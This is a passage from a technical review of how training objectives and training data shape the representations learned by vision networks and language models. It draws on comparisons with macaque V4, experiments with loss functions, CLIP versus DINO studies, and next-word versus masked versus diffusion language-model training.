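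The effect of variation also changed with depth. When networks learned to name categories, varying the object's position made position easier to decode from the middle layers and harder to decode from the last two. This result is compatible with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training suppresses irrelevant properties, because a network can compute a property in earlier layers and discard it in later ones.

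### Area V4

Recordings from single neurons show a larger effect of the task. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) recorded from V1 and V4 while two macaques viewed thousands of photographs. They then predicted the neurons' responses from the activity of each of 23 Taskonomy networks, using whichever layer worked best.

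The training task made little difference to how well networks predicted the responses of neurons in V1. The best networks had learned to label each pixel with its object, estimate depth, or divide the image into regions, and their predictions all had a correlation of about 0.69 with the neurons' responses. In V4, the networks trained to classify scenes and objects did best, with correlations of 0.412 and 0.409, while those trained to detect edges or 2D keypoints did no better than an untrained network. Every other type of task closed at least 74% of the gap between an untrained network and the best type in V1, but the 2D tasks closed only 16% of that gap in V4.

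These results are compatible with Xie and colleagues' nearly constant V4 scores because the two groups chose different tasks. Estimating an object's distance or rotation requires a network to interpret the object. In Cadena and colleagues' study, networks trained on 3D tasks came closest behind object classification in matching V4, closing 81% of the gap between an untrained network and the one that classified scenes. The networks that matched V4 worst had learned tasks that can be done from small patches of the image. V4-like features seem to persist when the task changes from naming objects to judging their shape, but not when it changes to finding edges.

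Cadena and colleagues also combined networks in pairs. Every pair trained on two different tasks predicted V4 better than its better member did alone, by 3.9% on average, and adding an untrained network instead never helped as much. So each task produced some features that V4 neurons share and that the other network lacked, or at least did not represent in a form usable for the prediction. Chen and Bonner found almost no such features among their nine networks. However, the object and scene classifiers together predicted V4 about as well as the best pair of any kind, and adding a third task to that pair improved the prediction by 1.1% at most. Different combinations of tasks can therefore produce much the same features.

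The differences in V4 are small in absolute terms, and brain scans have given a different result. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* (2021) compared 18 task networks with scans of 16 people looking at indoor scenes. According to Cadena and colleagues, it found that 2D tasks best explained both V1 and V4. They suggest that scans can hide what individual cells respond to because each scan averages over many neurons.

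Training images may have mattered in V4 too. Every ImageNet network that Cadena and colleagues tried, including one trained without labels to match crops, predicted V4 responses better than the best Taskonomy network. The monkeys had been looking at ImageNet photographs, which gave the ImageNet networks an advantage. But Taskonomy networks also came last in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), which compared 47 models with brain scans of people watching short videos. Both comparisons changed the task as well as the images, so neither isolates the effect of the images.

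In a broader comparison of 224 models, published in *Nature Communications*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) examined architecture, task and training images. According to Höfling and colleagues, the comparison showed that very different architectures could match the brain equally well, and that the variety of training images had the most consistent influence on the match. This also supports a large role for data, but the study measured how well models match the brain, and models with different features can match it equally well.

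### Other reasons for a shared feature

If every network trained on one set of images learns the same feature, the images may have produced it, or every task in the comparison may have required it. Chen and Bonner give an extreme example. If all the networks had learned to count red pixels, the count would score as universal, even though it would be useful to few other networks. *Characterizing universal object representations* acknowledges a milder version of the problem, since its 162 models were mostly built for tasks people find useful. One way to check is to add tasks that don't require recognising anything. In Taskonomy, the networks trained on such tasks shared the least with other networks, so at least some of the shared features depend on what most tasks require.

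Networks could also share a feature because they share an architecture. All nine of Chen and Bonner's networks were ResNet-50s, as were the Taskonomy networks. To test this, Chen and Bonner analysed 19 networks with varied architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet, and found a similar set of shared, brain-like dimensions, so a single architecture is unlikely to be responsible for them. Architecture is a more plausible source of simpler features. Konkle and Alvarez found that untrained networks predicted responses in early visual areas about as well as trained ones did, though not in the most advanced region. Konkle and Alvarez's choice of normalisation, a step that rescales activity within each layer, accounted for part of this. Responses in early visual areas are therefore poor evidence of what a network learned from either its data or its objective.

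The score itself may be biased toward certain features. Chen and Bonner found that universal dimensions tend to be the principal components with the most variance. When they controlled for each component's rank, the correlation between universality and brain similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.32. They also tested each network using only its five most universal dimensions, and its similarity to the brain stayed about the same or rose slightly. This test used *representational similarity analysis*, which correlates the distances between images in two systems. The shared dimensions account for nearly all of that score, so it barely reflects whatever else the networks have learned.

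Lampinen and colleagues showed that this kind of analysis can be misleading by applying it to small networks that computed an easy feature, a hard feature or both. Networks that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to one another. If vision networks behave the same way, easy features will seem to survive a change of task, and harder features will seem unique to one network even when several have learned them.

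The other universality study partly answers this objection. It removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's table of similarities. Universal dimensions mattered no more to the table than dimensions peculiar to one network (the correlation between universality and importance was about zero), so sharing isn't merely a by-product of size. But the study kept only 50 dimensions per network, and took them from a table in which low-variance features barely register, so its result covers only prominent features and doesn't show whether faint ones are shared.

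Brain comparisons can also miss features that matter for a task. Konkle and Alvarez trained two networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, one to match crops of the same photograph and the other to name categories. The two fit the brain data about equally well, but in a nearest-neighbour test, the first network's features gave the correct category for a new photograph 37% of the time, compared with 59% for the second's.

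Höfling and colleagues proposed a stricter test. Each visual area in one person's brain predicts some areas of another person's brain better than others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A model that resembles an area should reproduce that pattern. On the usual scores, several models with different architectures, objectives and training data were effectively tied for the best match to most areas. The new test broke most of these ties. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn to predict hidden parts of videos, had the highest overall scores but failed the new test for most areas. No model reproduced the patterns as well as one human brain reproduces another's. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the regularities of natural scenes may give brains and models a common set of general-purpose features. These shared features would be enough for a moderate score even if brains and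 models carry out particular tasks differently.

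## Visual features that depend on the training signal

When Xie and colleagues changed what a network had to predict about an image, its representations changed mainly in the last few layers. Changing only the loss has a similar effect. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks to classify the same labeled ImageNet photographs with nine versions of the classification loss, using eight networks for each version. Some versions only add noise or a penalty to the standard loss.

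### Nine losses for the same labels

The networks' representations, compared using CKA, were very similar until about the thirteenth block of layers, where the last third of the network begins, and diverged after that. In the layer before the output, 93% of activations were above zero with the standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, but fewer than 25% were above zero with three of the alternatives.

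Seven of the eight alternatives improved accuracy on ImageNet, from 77.0% to between 77.5% and 77.9%. The researchers then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to the layer before the output, using eight other photo datasets. On most of these, the standard loss had produced the best features. For example, classifiers identified car models correctly 60.3% of the time with features from the standard loss, 15.3% with those from squared error, and 36.7% with those from cosine softmax, which had tied for the highest accuracy on ImageNet.

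The likely reason is that the losses pack the images of a class together more or less tightly. Kornblith and colleagues measured this as

R² = 1 − (average distance between images of the same class) / (average distance between any two images)

where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The standard loss gave 0.349, so two images of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as two images picked at random. Squared error gave 0.845, which brings that figure down to about 15%. The more tightly a loss packed its classes, the worse its features did on other collections (rank correlation of −0.93).

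Cosine softmax shows how a loss can cause this. It compares a photograph's representation with one weight vector per class, and computes probabilities from e^(s/τ), where s is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant called the temperature. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in similarity makes the correct class about 22,000 times as probable as a rival, so moving the representation closer to the correct vector barely reduces the loss. At τ = 0.08, the same lead makes the correct class only 3.5 times as probable, so training keeps moving the representation of every minivan towards the "minivan" vector. Representations that differ from each other can't all align with that vector, so training shrinks the differences between minivans that a classifier of car models needs.

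| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 51.8% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 38.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

Accuracy on ImageNet is the same in the last two rows, but accuracy on cars falls by 13 points from the first of them to the second. Someone who looked only at accuracy on the training task would not notice that the features had changed.

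Tightly packed classes help when the new task uses the same classes. When Kornblith and colleagues refitted the ImageNet classifier from only 40,000 photographs, the standard loss gave the worst features. It also lost its lead on a collection of cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes. The researchers describe the more tightly packed features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training photographs.

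Despite these results, the networks may not have lost the information altogether. When the researchers retrained every layer on the car photographs instead of freezing the network, accuracy was 91.3% for both the standard loss and cosine softmax, and 91.4% for squared error. The earlier layers, which hardly depended on the loss, probably still carried most of what the new task needed, although the networks could also have learned it during retraining. Xu and Zheng's theorem implies that, for many losses on labels, the best features drop every difference within a class. In practice, trained networks keep some of these differences, and the loss affects how much they keep.

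The same trade-off appears between two parts of a single network. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares a network's encoder with its projector, a smaller set of layers on top. The projector packed the training classes more tightly and made fewer errors on them (12.6% against 15.5%), but its average error on eight other datasets was 66.4%, compared with 41.9% for the encoder. Tight packing may not have to raise error on other datasets this much. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that, in networks trained without labels, images of a class need to cluster only along the directions that distinguish classes, so they could still differ in other ways.

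### CLIP and DINO on the same images

ImageNet's labels put all minivans in one class, but a web caption may give the make and model. Liu and colleagues, who also tested the change to CLIP's loss, measured how much captions matter by training CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images. DINO learns from images alone, by matching different views of the same photograph. Both networks had the same architecture and went through the images 20 times. Linear probes then gave these accuracies:

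| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The networks were equally good at telling broad kinds of object apart, but CLIP was far better with cars and clearly better with birds. Flowers are an exception, so captions don't help with every fine distinction. This may be because people usually name the model when they post a picture of a car but often don't name the species when they post a flower, though the study did not test this.

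Some of these differences also depend on the training images. Liu and colleagues tested the publicly released versions of CLIP and DINO, which learned from different images. The gap on cars was about the same (80.8% against 61.2%), but the gap on birds was only about four points (74.9% against 71.0%). The released DINO learned from ImageNet, which has dozens of categories for bird species and almost none for particular models of car. With enough photographs of birds, a network may learn from images alone most of what captions would add.

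The researchers searched for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in either CLIP or DINO and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or the same written text in different styles. Pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours and visual style. The shared colours are a little surprising, because view-matching methods like DINO usually scramble colours during training. The researchers selected pairs for disagreement, so the pairs show what kinds of disagreement exist but not how common they are.

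Two small tests measured the difference more directly. CLIP separated images of different letters and digits more than DINO did, with an average similarity of 0.713 against 0.877. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO separated the images slightly more (0.478 against 0.497). The evidence that captions make a network more sensitive to writing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make it less sensitive to patterns.

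The networks also differed most in reading text when the researchers attached each one to a language model and asked questions about images. CLIP scored 47.5% on questions that required reading text in the image, and DINO scored 40.0%. Their scores were within half a point of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. These gaps depended partly on the language model. With a different one, CLIP's lead in reading shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8, and it gained a 3.9-point lead on general questions.

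### Images alone at 7 billion parameters

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison at a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained networks with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 2 billion web images. They trained some with CLIP, which also used the images' captions, and others with DINOv2, a later version of DINO that used only the images. They then froze each network, attached it to a language model, and tested it on 16 sets of questions about images. On average, the DINOv2 networks did worse than the CLIP networks up to 3 billion parameters and slightly better from 5 billion.

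| Questions | DINOv2, 1 billion parameters | CLIP, 1 billion | DINOv2, 7 billion | CLIP, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Text and charts | 23.3 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Visual detail | 55.6 | 54.2 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

At 7 billion parameters, CLIP and DINOv2 had similar average scores, but CLIP was still better with text and charts, and DINOv2 was six points better on questions about visual detail. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that the two objectives produced the same features.

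Training the largest DINOv2 network on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, counting repeats, raised its score on text and charts from 31.4 to 39.4, which closed the remaining gap with a CLIP network of the same size. But its features became less useful for some other tasks. The overlap score of linear probes that divided images into labelled regions fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and the error of probes that estimated depth rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The objective and the image collection did not change, so the length of training also affects which features are easiest to read out.

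Fan and colleagues then changed the images and kept the objective fixed. They used a small vision-language model to select images of charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. A 2-billion-parameter DINOv2 network trained only on these images scored 40.4 on text and charts. The same network trained on the whole collection for the same number of examples scored 26.8, and CLIP scored 36.1. This is good evidence that changing the input distribution can substitute for captions for one group of features. But it is not a fair comparison of the two objectives, because CLIP was not trained on the filtered images. The filter also introduced some knowledge of language, since the model that selected the images had learned from text.

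The objective still made a difference among networks trained without captions. The researchers trained another series with masked autoencoding, the task of reconstructing hidden pixels. At 5 billion parameters, the network in this series scored 32.7 on text and charts, compared with 30.2 for DINOv2, but its overall average was lower (51.5 against 52.8). Matching views, as DINOv2 does, may neglect lettering more than a pixel loss does, because a word that appears in one crop is often missing from the other. A pixel loss might also neglect lettering to some extent, since letters cover few pixels.

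### What scale makes up for

The two comparisons of CLIP with image-only training agree more than their headlines suggest. On questions about images, Liu and colleagues also found that CLIP and DINO had nearly equal average scores (41.4% and 40.7%) and that CLIP was better at reading text. Their large gaps came from linear probes for cars and birds, which Fan and colleagues did not run. Results from the released version of DINOv2 can't settle the matter, because its designers gathered a million training images similar to those in the car test and another million similar to those in the bird test.

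Scale probably explains part of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues' networks had about 86 million parameters and saw 200 million images, counting repeats. The largest networks in the other study were about 80 times as large and saw 10 to 40 times as many images. A small network trained on images alone has to leave out many details, and its objective doesn't favour the shape of a headlight over the pattern of the paving. Captions that name the car make the headlight's shape more useful. A larger network can encode both details, so what it keeps depends less on captions.

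The tests also differ in how much help they give the network. A linear probe has to identify each car model using a single weighted sum of the visual features. Before the question-answering tests, the researchers trained the language model on many questions and answers about images, which taught it how to interpret the visual features and what to call them. Training on images alone can't teach a network that people call a certain shape a Honda Civic, but it can teach the network to tell that shape from others, and later training can add the name.

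The gap on cars would therefore probably shrink with scale, but neither study shows that it would close. Together, they show that captions matter most when capacity and training examples are scarce, and that how well a model reads text depends heavily on how much text its training images contain.

### Eight classes instead of a thousand

A caption carries more information than a label, but richer targets may not always produce better features. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on ImageNet photographs with as few as two classes and compared them with networks trained in the same way on the usual 1,000.

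To make the labels, they passed every photograph through a pretrained network, such as CLIP, and computed the principal components of its representations. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gave two classes, splitting at the median of the second as well gave four, and using n components gave 2ⁿ. With CLIP, the first component separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second had big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other. They then trained a new network from random weights to predict these classes. With eight classes, each label carries at most three bits, compared with about ten for the usual labels.

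A network trained on only eight classes resembled activity in the higher visual areas of people and macaques at least as closely as the 1,000-class network did. The difference was larger when the networks were compared with human judgments of similarity. Mehta and Bonner used an existing set of 4.7 million trials, in each of which one of about 12,000 people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. From these choices, they estimated how similar people find each pair of 1,854 kinds of object, then correlated the estimates with the similarities in each network. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched people better than every released model they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It matched people better than the 1,000-class network did on 82% of the kinds of object. Even networks trained on coarse labels for only 10,000 photographs matched people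 better than the 1,000-class network trained on a million.

The content of the classes mattered more than their number. When the researchers computed the principal components from raw pixels, the classes reflected brightness and coarse colour patterns, and networks trained on these classes resembled the higher visual areas less than an untrained network did. The photographs, architecture and number of classes were the same as before, so this is strong evidence that the training target can determine which features dominate a representation.

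The source of the classes makes the result harder to interpret, because they came from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. Each label gives the new network at most three bits of information about its photograph, but CLIP's training determined which three bits. Labels from DINOv3, which was trained without captions, also worked, and with eight or more classes they did better than the 1,000 classes on human judgments. The researchers also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These equalled the 1,000 classes on brain similarity and beat them on human judgments, but did slightly worse than the eight classes from CLIP. So the method works without captions or a trained network to produce the labels, but it needs distinctions that pixel statistics alone did not supply.

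A network can also match human judgments more closely without having learned more about objects. When people pick the odd one out, they largely go by broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, and coarse labels train a network to separate broad groups. The comparison used representational similarity analysis, which depends on the most prominent features. Mehta and Bonner instead predicted human brain activity by regression, which can give faint features more weight. On that test, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 equalled it. Much of the advantage of coarse labels therefore seems to come from which features they make prominent. Loss of detail alone does not explain the advantage, because keeping only the top principal components of the 1,000-class network did not reproduce it.

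### Accidents in photographs and cartoons

Scores like these do not identify individual features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for them in CLIP and DINOv2. A *sparse autoencoder* describes each pattern of a network's activity as a sum of a few features from a learned list, as Olshausen and Field did for patches of photographs. The list in the 2025 study had 24,576 features. To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the images that activated it most.

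One CLIP feature responded to car crashes, crashed planes, cartoons of collisions and damaged metal. These images share few colours or shapes, but a caption for any of them could easily contain the word "crash". The closest feature the researchers found in DINOv2 responded to only some of these images, and most strongly to photographs that did not show accidents. Another CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The closest DINOv2 feature they found also responded to the Brazilian images, but most strongly to lamps.

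Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to language supervision, which is plausible because training on captions encourages a network to group images that look nothing alike. But CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images. CLIP trained on captioned images from the web, while DINOv2's designers chose most of its 142 million images for their resemblance to existing test collections, such as those for pets, aircraft and landmarks. DINOv2 may therefore have seen fewer cartoons of car crashes. Separating the two explanations would require looking for the accident feature in a pair of networks trained on the same images, such as Liu and colleagues' CLIP and DINO.

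The absence of a single matching feature is also weak evidence that DINOv2 can't represent accidents. The concept could be spread over several of the autoencoder's features, in which case a linear probe trained on examples of accidents might still find it. For some other features, the researchers tested whether the network's output depended on them. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's representation of a blue jay, a classifier that read the representation changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They did not report such a test for the accident feature.

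### Similar geometry, different sensitivity

Different objectives can also produce networks whose representations look alike by standard measures but respond to different changes in the image. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested 26 released networks on pictures of simple shapes. A network succeeded if its representation of one picture was closest to that of another picture with the same shapes in the same positions but entirely different colours. The alternatives had the same shapes in different positions. To succeed, a network has to represent where each shape is, not just which shapes are present.

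A common way to describe the overall geometry of a representation is *isotropy*, the share of variance that lies outside the largest principal component. It had almost no relation to success in the test (correlation of 0.11). CKA and similar comparisons between networks did not predict success either. Chung and Kim got better predictions from the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each number in the representation changes when each pixel changes slightly. Its singular values σᵢ measure how strongly the network responds to different independent changes in the image. They summarised these as an effective rank:

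effective rank = (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²

If a network responds equally strongly to four kinds of change, its effective rank is 4. If it responds ten times as strongly to one as to each of the others, its effective rank is about 1.6. Across the 26 networks, effective rank correlated with success (correlation 0.69).

| Network | Training signal | Isotropy | Effective rank | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
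| Barlow Twins | Matching views, with decorrelated units | 0.91 | 28.8 | 44.6% |
| DINOv2 | Matching views | 0.94 | 24.2 | 30.2% |
| ViT | Labels | 0.94 | 17.1 | 15.6% |
| CLIP | Captions | 0.91 | 20.8 | 13.8% |

Barlow Twins, named after Barlow's theory of redundancy reduction, penalises correlations between units. It has the same isotropy as CLIP and more than three times as many correct matches.

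Chung and Kim attribute the difference to which changes in the representation affect each loss. If a small change in the image alters the representation in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, training doesn't directly strengthen or weaken that response. A loss on labels constrains responses along the directions that separate classes, and a loss on captions constrains them along the directions that captions describe. Swapping a circle and a square usually affects neither loss. A penalty on correlated units acts on how all the units respond together when the designers alter the image, which favours responses to many different changes. Training lowered the effective rank of every network they tested from its value at random weights, so on this account objectives differ mainly in how much of the initial sensitivity they preserve.

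Effective rank alone is not enough to predict the share of correct matches. A masked autoencoder had an effective rank of 27.9, almost as high as Barlow Twins, but got only 18.2% of matches right. It also did no better than chance at a simpler task, deciding whether two pictures had the same layout despite different colours. Effective rank and accuracy on that task together explained 78% of the variation in correct matches.

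The comparison of the 26 networks is also not controlled, because they differ in architecture and training data as well as objective. The three with the most correct matches were all ResNet-50s, while most of the others were transformers. Effective rank measured in untrained versions of the networks did not predict success. This makes architecture a less likely explanation for the differences in rank, but architecture could still affect the matching itself. A network's sensitivity also depends on more than its objective. Among 13 versions of CLIP with the same objective but different training data and sizes, those with a higher effective rank were better at telling correct captions of natural photographs from subtly altered ones (correlation of 0.69).

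## Language models trained on the same text with different objectives

Changing the objective while keeping the data fixed is easier with text than with photographs, because the prediction target is usually part of the text itself. Researchers can train several models on the same text and change only which words each model predicts.

### Three ways to hide words

The table shows what three objectives require for the sentence "The bank was muddy after the flood."

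| Objective | What the model might see | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | The bank was | What people say about banks of any kind |
| Masked-word prediction | The ___ was muddy after the flood | Which things get muddy in a flood |
| Masked diffusion | ___ ___ was ___ ___ the ___ | Mostly grammar and which words are common |

*Next-word prediction*, the usual way to train chatbots, minimises

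loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the word at position t. (Strictly, these are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model never sees later words, so its representation of "bank" can't yet reflect the flood.

*Masked-word prediction* hides randomly chosen words, often between 15% and 50% of the text. The model sees the words on both sides of each gap, and the loss sums −log p(xᵢ | visible words) over the hidden positions. *Masked diffusion* uses almost the same loss but draws a new share r of words to hide for each text, from 0 to 1, and divides the loss by r. A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with every word hidden and filling in the gaps over several steps.

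All three objectives use targets from the same text and score the model by the log probability it assigns to them. They differ in which words are inputs and which are targets, and therefore in which conditional probabilities the model has to learn.

### Guessing letters and random numbers

An early test used much stranger targets. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained versions of BERT, a well-known masked-word model, on the same books and Wikipedia articles with five objectives:

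- predict the masked word;
- detect which words someone has shuffled or replaced at random;
- predict only the first character of the masked word;
- add up the numeric codes of the masked word's letters, divide by 5 and predict the remainder;
- predict a random number from 0 to 4.

The letter codes of "bank" add up to 412 and those of "muddy" to 547, and both sums leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The researchers considered the last three objectives linguistically unmotivated because a person could hardly guess the answers.

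They then trained probes to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, whether the main verb was past or present, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether a noun or verb had been replaced by an odd one. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on each of these probing tasks. The last column shows the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task. The untrained model's scores come from an earlier study.

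| Target | Swapped words | Tense | Subject number | Odd word | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked word | 86.5 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 61.7 | 79.8 |
| Altered words | 91.3 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 59.6 | 79.8 |
| First character | 85.0 | 86.0 | 88.9 | 56.5 | 76.7 |
| Remainder | 82.7 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| Random number | 68.9 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 50.4 | 56.4 |
| None (untrained) | 50.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 50.6 | |

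The remainder model matched the masked-word model on tense and number. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the data and model size may matter more than the objective, and that all the models mainly learn which words occur together.

The probes only partly support that explanation. Swapping two neighbouring words leaves the same words in the sentence, so a model that knew only which words share a sentence could not detect the swap. Four of the models detected it more than 80% of the time, so they had learned something about word order. The odd-word test depends more directly on which words belong together, and on that test the masked-word model scored almost three times as far above chance as the remainder model.

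There is also a simpler reason why the strange targets worked. The remainder is a fixed function of the hidden word, so the best prediction is

p(remainder | context) = Σ p(word | context)

where the sum runs over all words with that remainder. To predict it well, a model has to know which words fit the gap. The target is hard for a person to work out, but it still carries information about language. Only the random numbers carry none.

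The results from the random-number models cast doubt on the probes. In a smaller, eight-layer version of BERT, the random-number model scored 86.1% on tense and the masked-word model 85.9%. The full-sized random-number model did far worse, but Alajrami and Aletras had trained it with a learning rate one-twentieth of the masked-word model's, which may explain the drop. A probe is a poor way to tell objectives apart if a model with a meaningless target scores as well as one with a meaningful target. These probes were small neural networks trained on 100,000 labelled sentences, so they may have learned to identify tense largely by themselves. Or the text may have shaped the model despite the random targets, as photographs did in the experiments by Maennel and colleagues. Probing untrained copies of the smaller models would help to distinguish these explanations.

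Reporting only the best layer also hid some differences. In the sixth of twelve layers, probes for swapped words were right 83.3% of the time for the altered-words model, 69.6% for the remainder model, 60.0% for the masked-word model and 50.0% for the first-character model. The models ended up with similar information, but it became available at different depths. The masked-word model led the remainder model on GLUE by 4.3 points with four layers, 3.5 with eight and 4.6 with twelve, so the lead showed no sign of disappearing or growing with model size within this small range.

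### Next-word training followed by masked training

A larger comparison used two objectives that people actually choose between. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained text encoders, models that turn text into representations for other tasks. Their 38 models had 210 million to 1 billion parameters. The main runs used 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and every model saw the same samples in the same order. The researchers then trained each model further on 12 datasets. These are the average scores for models with 610 million parameters:

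| Task | Next-word only | Masked only | Next-word for the first quarter, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 83.6 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Labelling names | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 42.1 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Retrieving documents | 76.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

Masked training did better on tasks that required relating distant parts of a text. Next-word training did just as well at marking names of people, places and organisations, which usually depends less on the whole passage. The gap in question answering comes largely from one difficult dataset, on which the next-word model scored 0.4 and the masked model 39.9. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, they scored 69.4 and 77.8 respectively.

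The mixed schedule probably does best because next-word training learns faster at first. After 2,000 of the 42,000 steps, next-word models scored 47.8 on retrieval and masked models 30.6. This is probably because next-word training gets an error signal from every word, while masked training in these runs got one only from the 40% of words that were hidden. Next-word models then levelled off and masked models overtook them. Starting with next-word prediction gives the model useful features early, and masked training then teaches it to use the words that come later. The best proportion of each is less certain, because an even split scored only 59.5 on finding answers, with large variation between runs.

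This order also works when the next-word model is already fully trained. After another 22,000 steps of masked training, one such model scored 88.4 on classification, compared with 87.5 for a masked model given the same amount of extra training. It still scored a point lower than the masked model on finding answers.

This experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training target. Next-word training, unlike masked training, has to block the model's access to later words. During the final training on each task, every model could read in both directions, which was new to the next-word models and may explain some of their disadvantage. The scores also measure how well a model can learn a task, which is weaker evidence about the features it had beforehand.

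### More questions from the same text

The choice of objective matters more when text is scarce. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 next-word models and 100 masked diffusion models on small samples of web text, with the same basic architecture and training settings. On 100 million tokens, the next-word models had much lower loss on new text after a single pass. They reached their best loss, 3.71, after 50 passes and began to overfit with more training. The diffusion models reached 3.55 after 500 passes and were still improving.

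Masking produces more distinct predictions from the same text, which helps explain this. A next-word model makes seven predictions from the seven-word sentence about the bank, the same ones on every pass. With masking, each of the seven words can be the target while any combination of the other six is visible, which makes 7 × 2⁶ = 448 predictions. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by training next-word models on the same text in several scrambled orders. With 16 orders, a next-word model came close to the diffusion models' loss. Randomly hiding input words while keeping the usual order did not help.

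Training on the extra questions takes more computation. The computation needed for diffusion to overtake next-word training grows as the number of unique tokens to the power 2.17, so doubling the text requires about 4.5 times as much computation. With plenty of fresh text, next-word training is the better choice. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in small models trained on identical data, where next-word training improved faster and overfitted earlier. Of 1,000 samples from each model, 93.4% of the diffusion model's had unique openings, compared with 3.3% of the next-word model's, but the diffusion model's text was less fluent.

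These results all measure performance. Evidence about features comes from less controlled comparisons. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, probed three kinds of model (next-word, masked and diffusion) for six relations between words, such as opposites, or parts and wholes. The form of the word tended to matter more in the next-word model, while its context mattered more in the masked and diffusion models. This would be expected if only the masked and diffusion models can use the text that follows a word.

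*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaDA, a diffusion model, with Qwen2.5, a next-word model. LLaDA's first 13 layers changed the representation very little. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems with six layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept 42% with four skipped. The two models had different training data, so the objective may not be the cause. A third model, Dream, began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and then went through diffusion training. Its layers still behaved like Qwen2.5's, which suggests that a model's earlier objective can have a lasting effect on its representations.

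### What masked prediction barely constrains

In next-word prediction, the probabilities of successive words multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so a model that predicts every next word perfectly has the right probability for every text. By contrast, Cai and Shi (2026) show in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* that masked prediction can barely constrain what a model learns about how common different types of text are.

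Suppose half of the training texts are computer code and half are prose. A model has learned each type perfectly but gives code a prior probability of 90%. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies its odds in favour of code by nine, whatever the visible words are. If those words favour prose by a million to one, the model's odds for prose are 111,111 to one, and it fills in the missing words almost exactly as it would with the correct prior.

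The mistake raises the loss only when the model is unsure which type of text it is looking at. The table gives the increase for a text in which the visible words point to the right type with the stated odds:

| Odds from the visible words | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Even (nothing visible) | 0.51 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0000036 |

Cai and Shi prove that, up to constants, the increase equals the error in the proportions (measured as the value in the first row) times the remaining uncertainty about the type. If each visible word adds evidence, that uncertainty shrinks exponentially with the number of visible words. In a next-word model, the total increase from the same error is 0.51 regardless of text length, because the model predicts the opening words before the type can be inferred.

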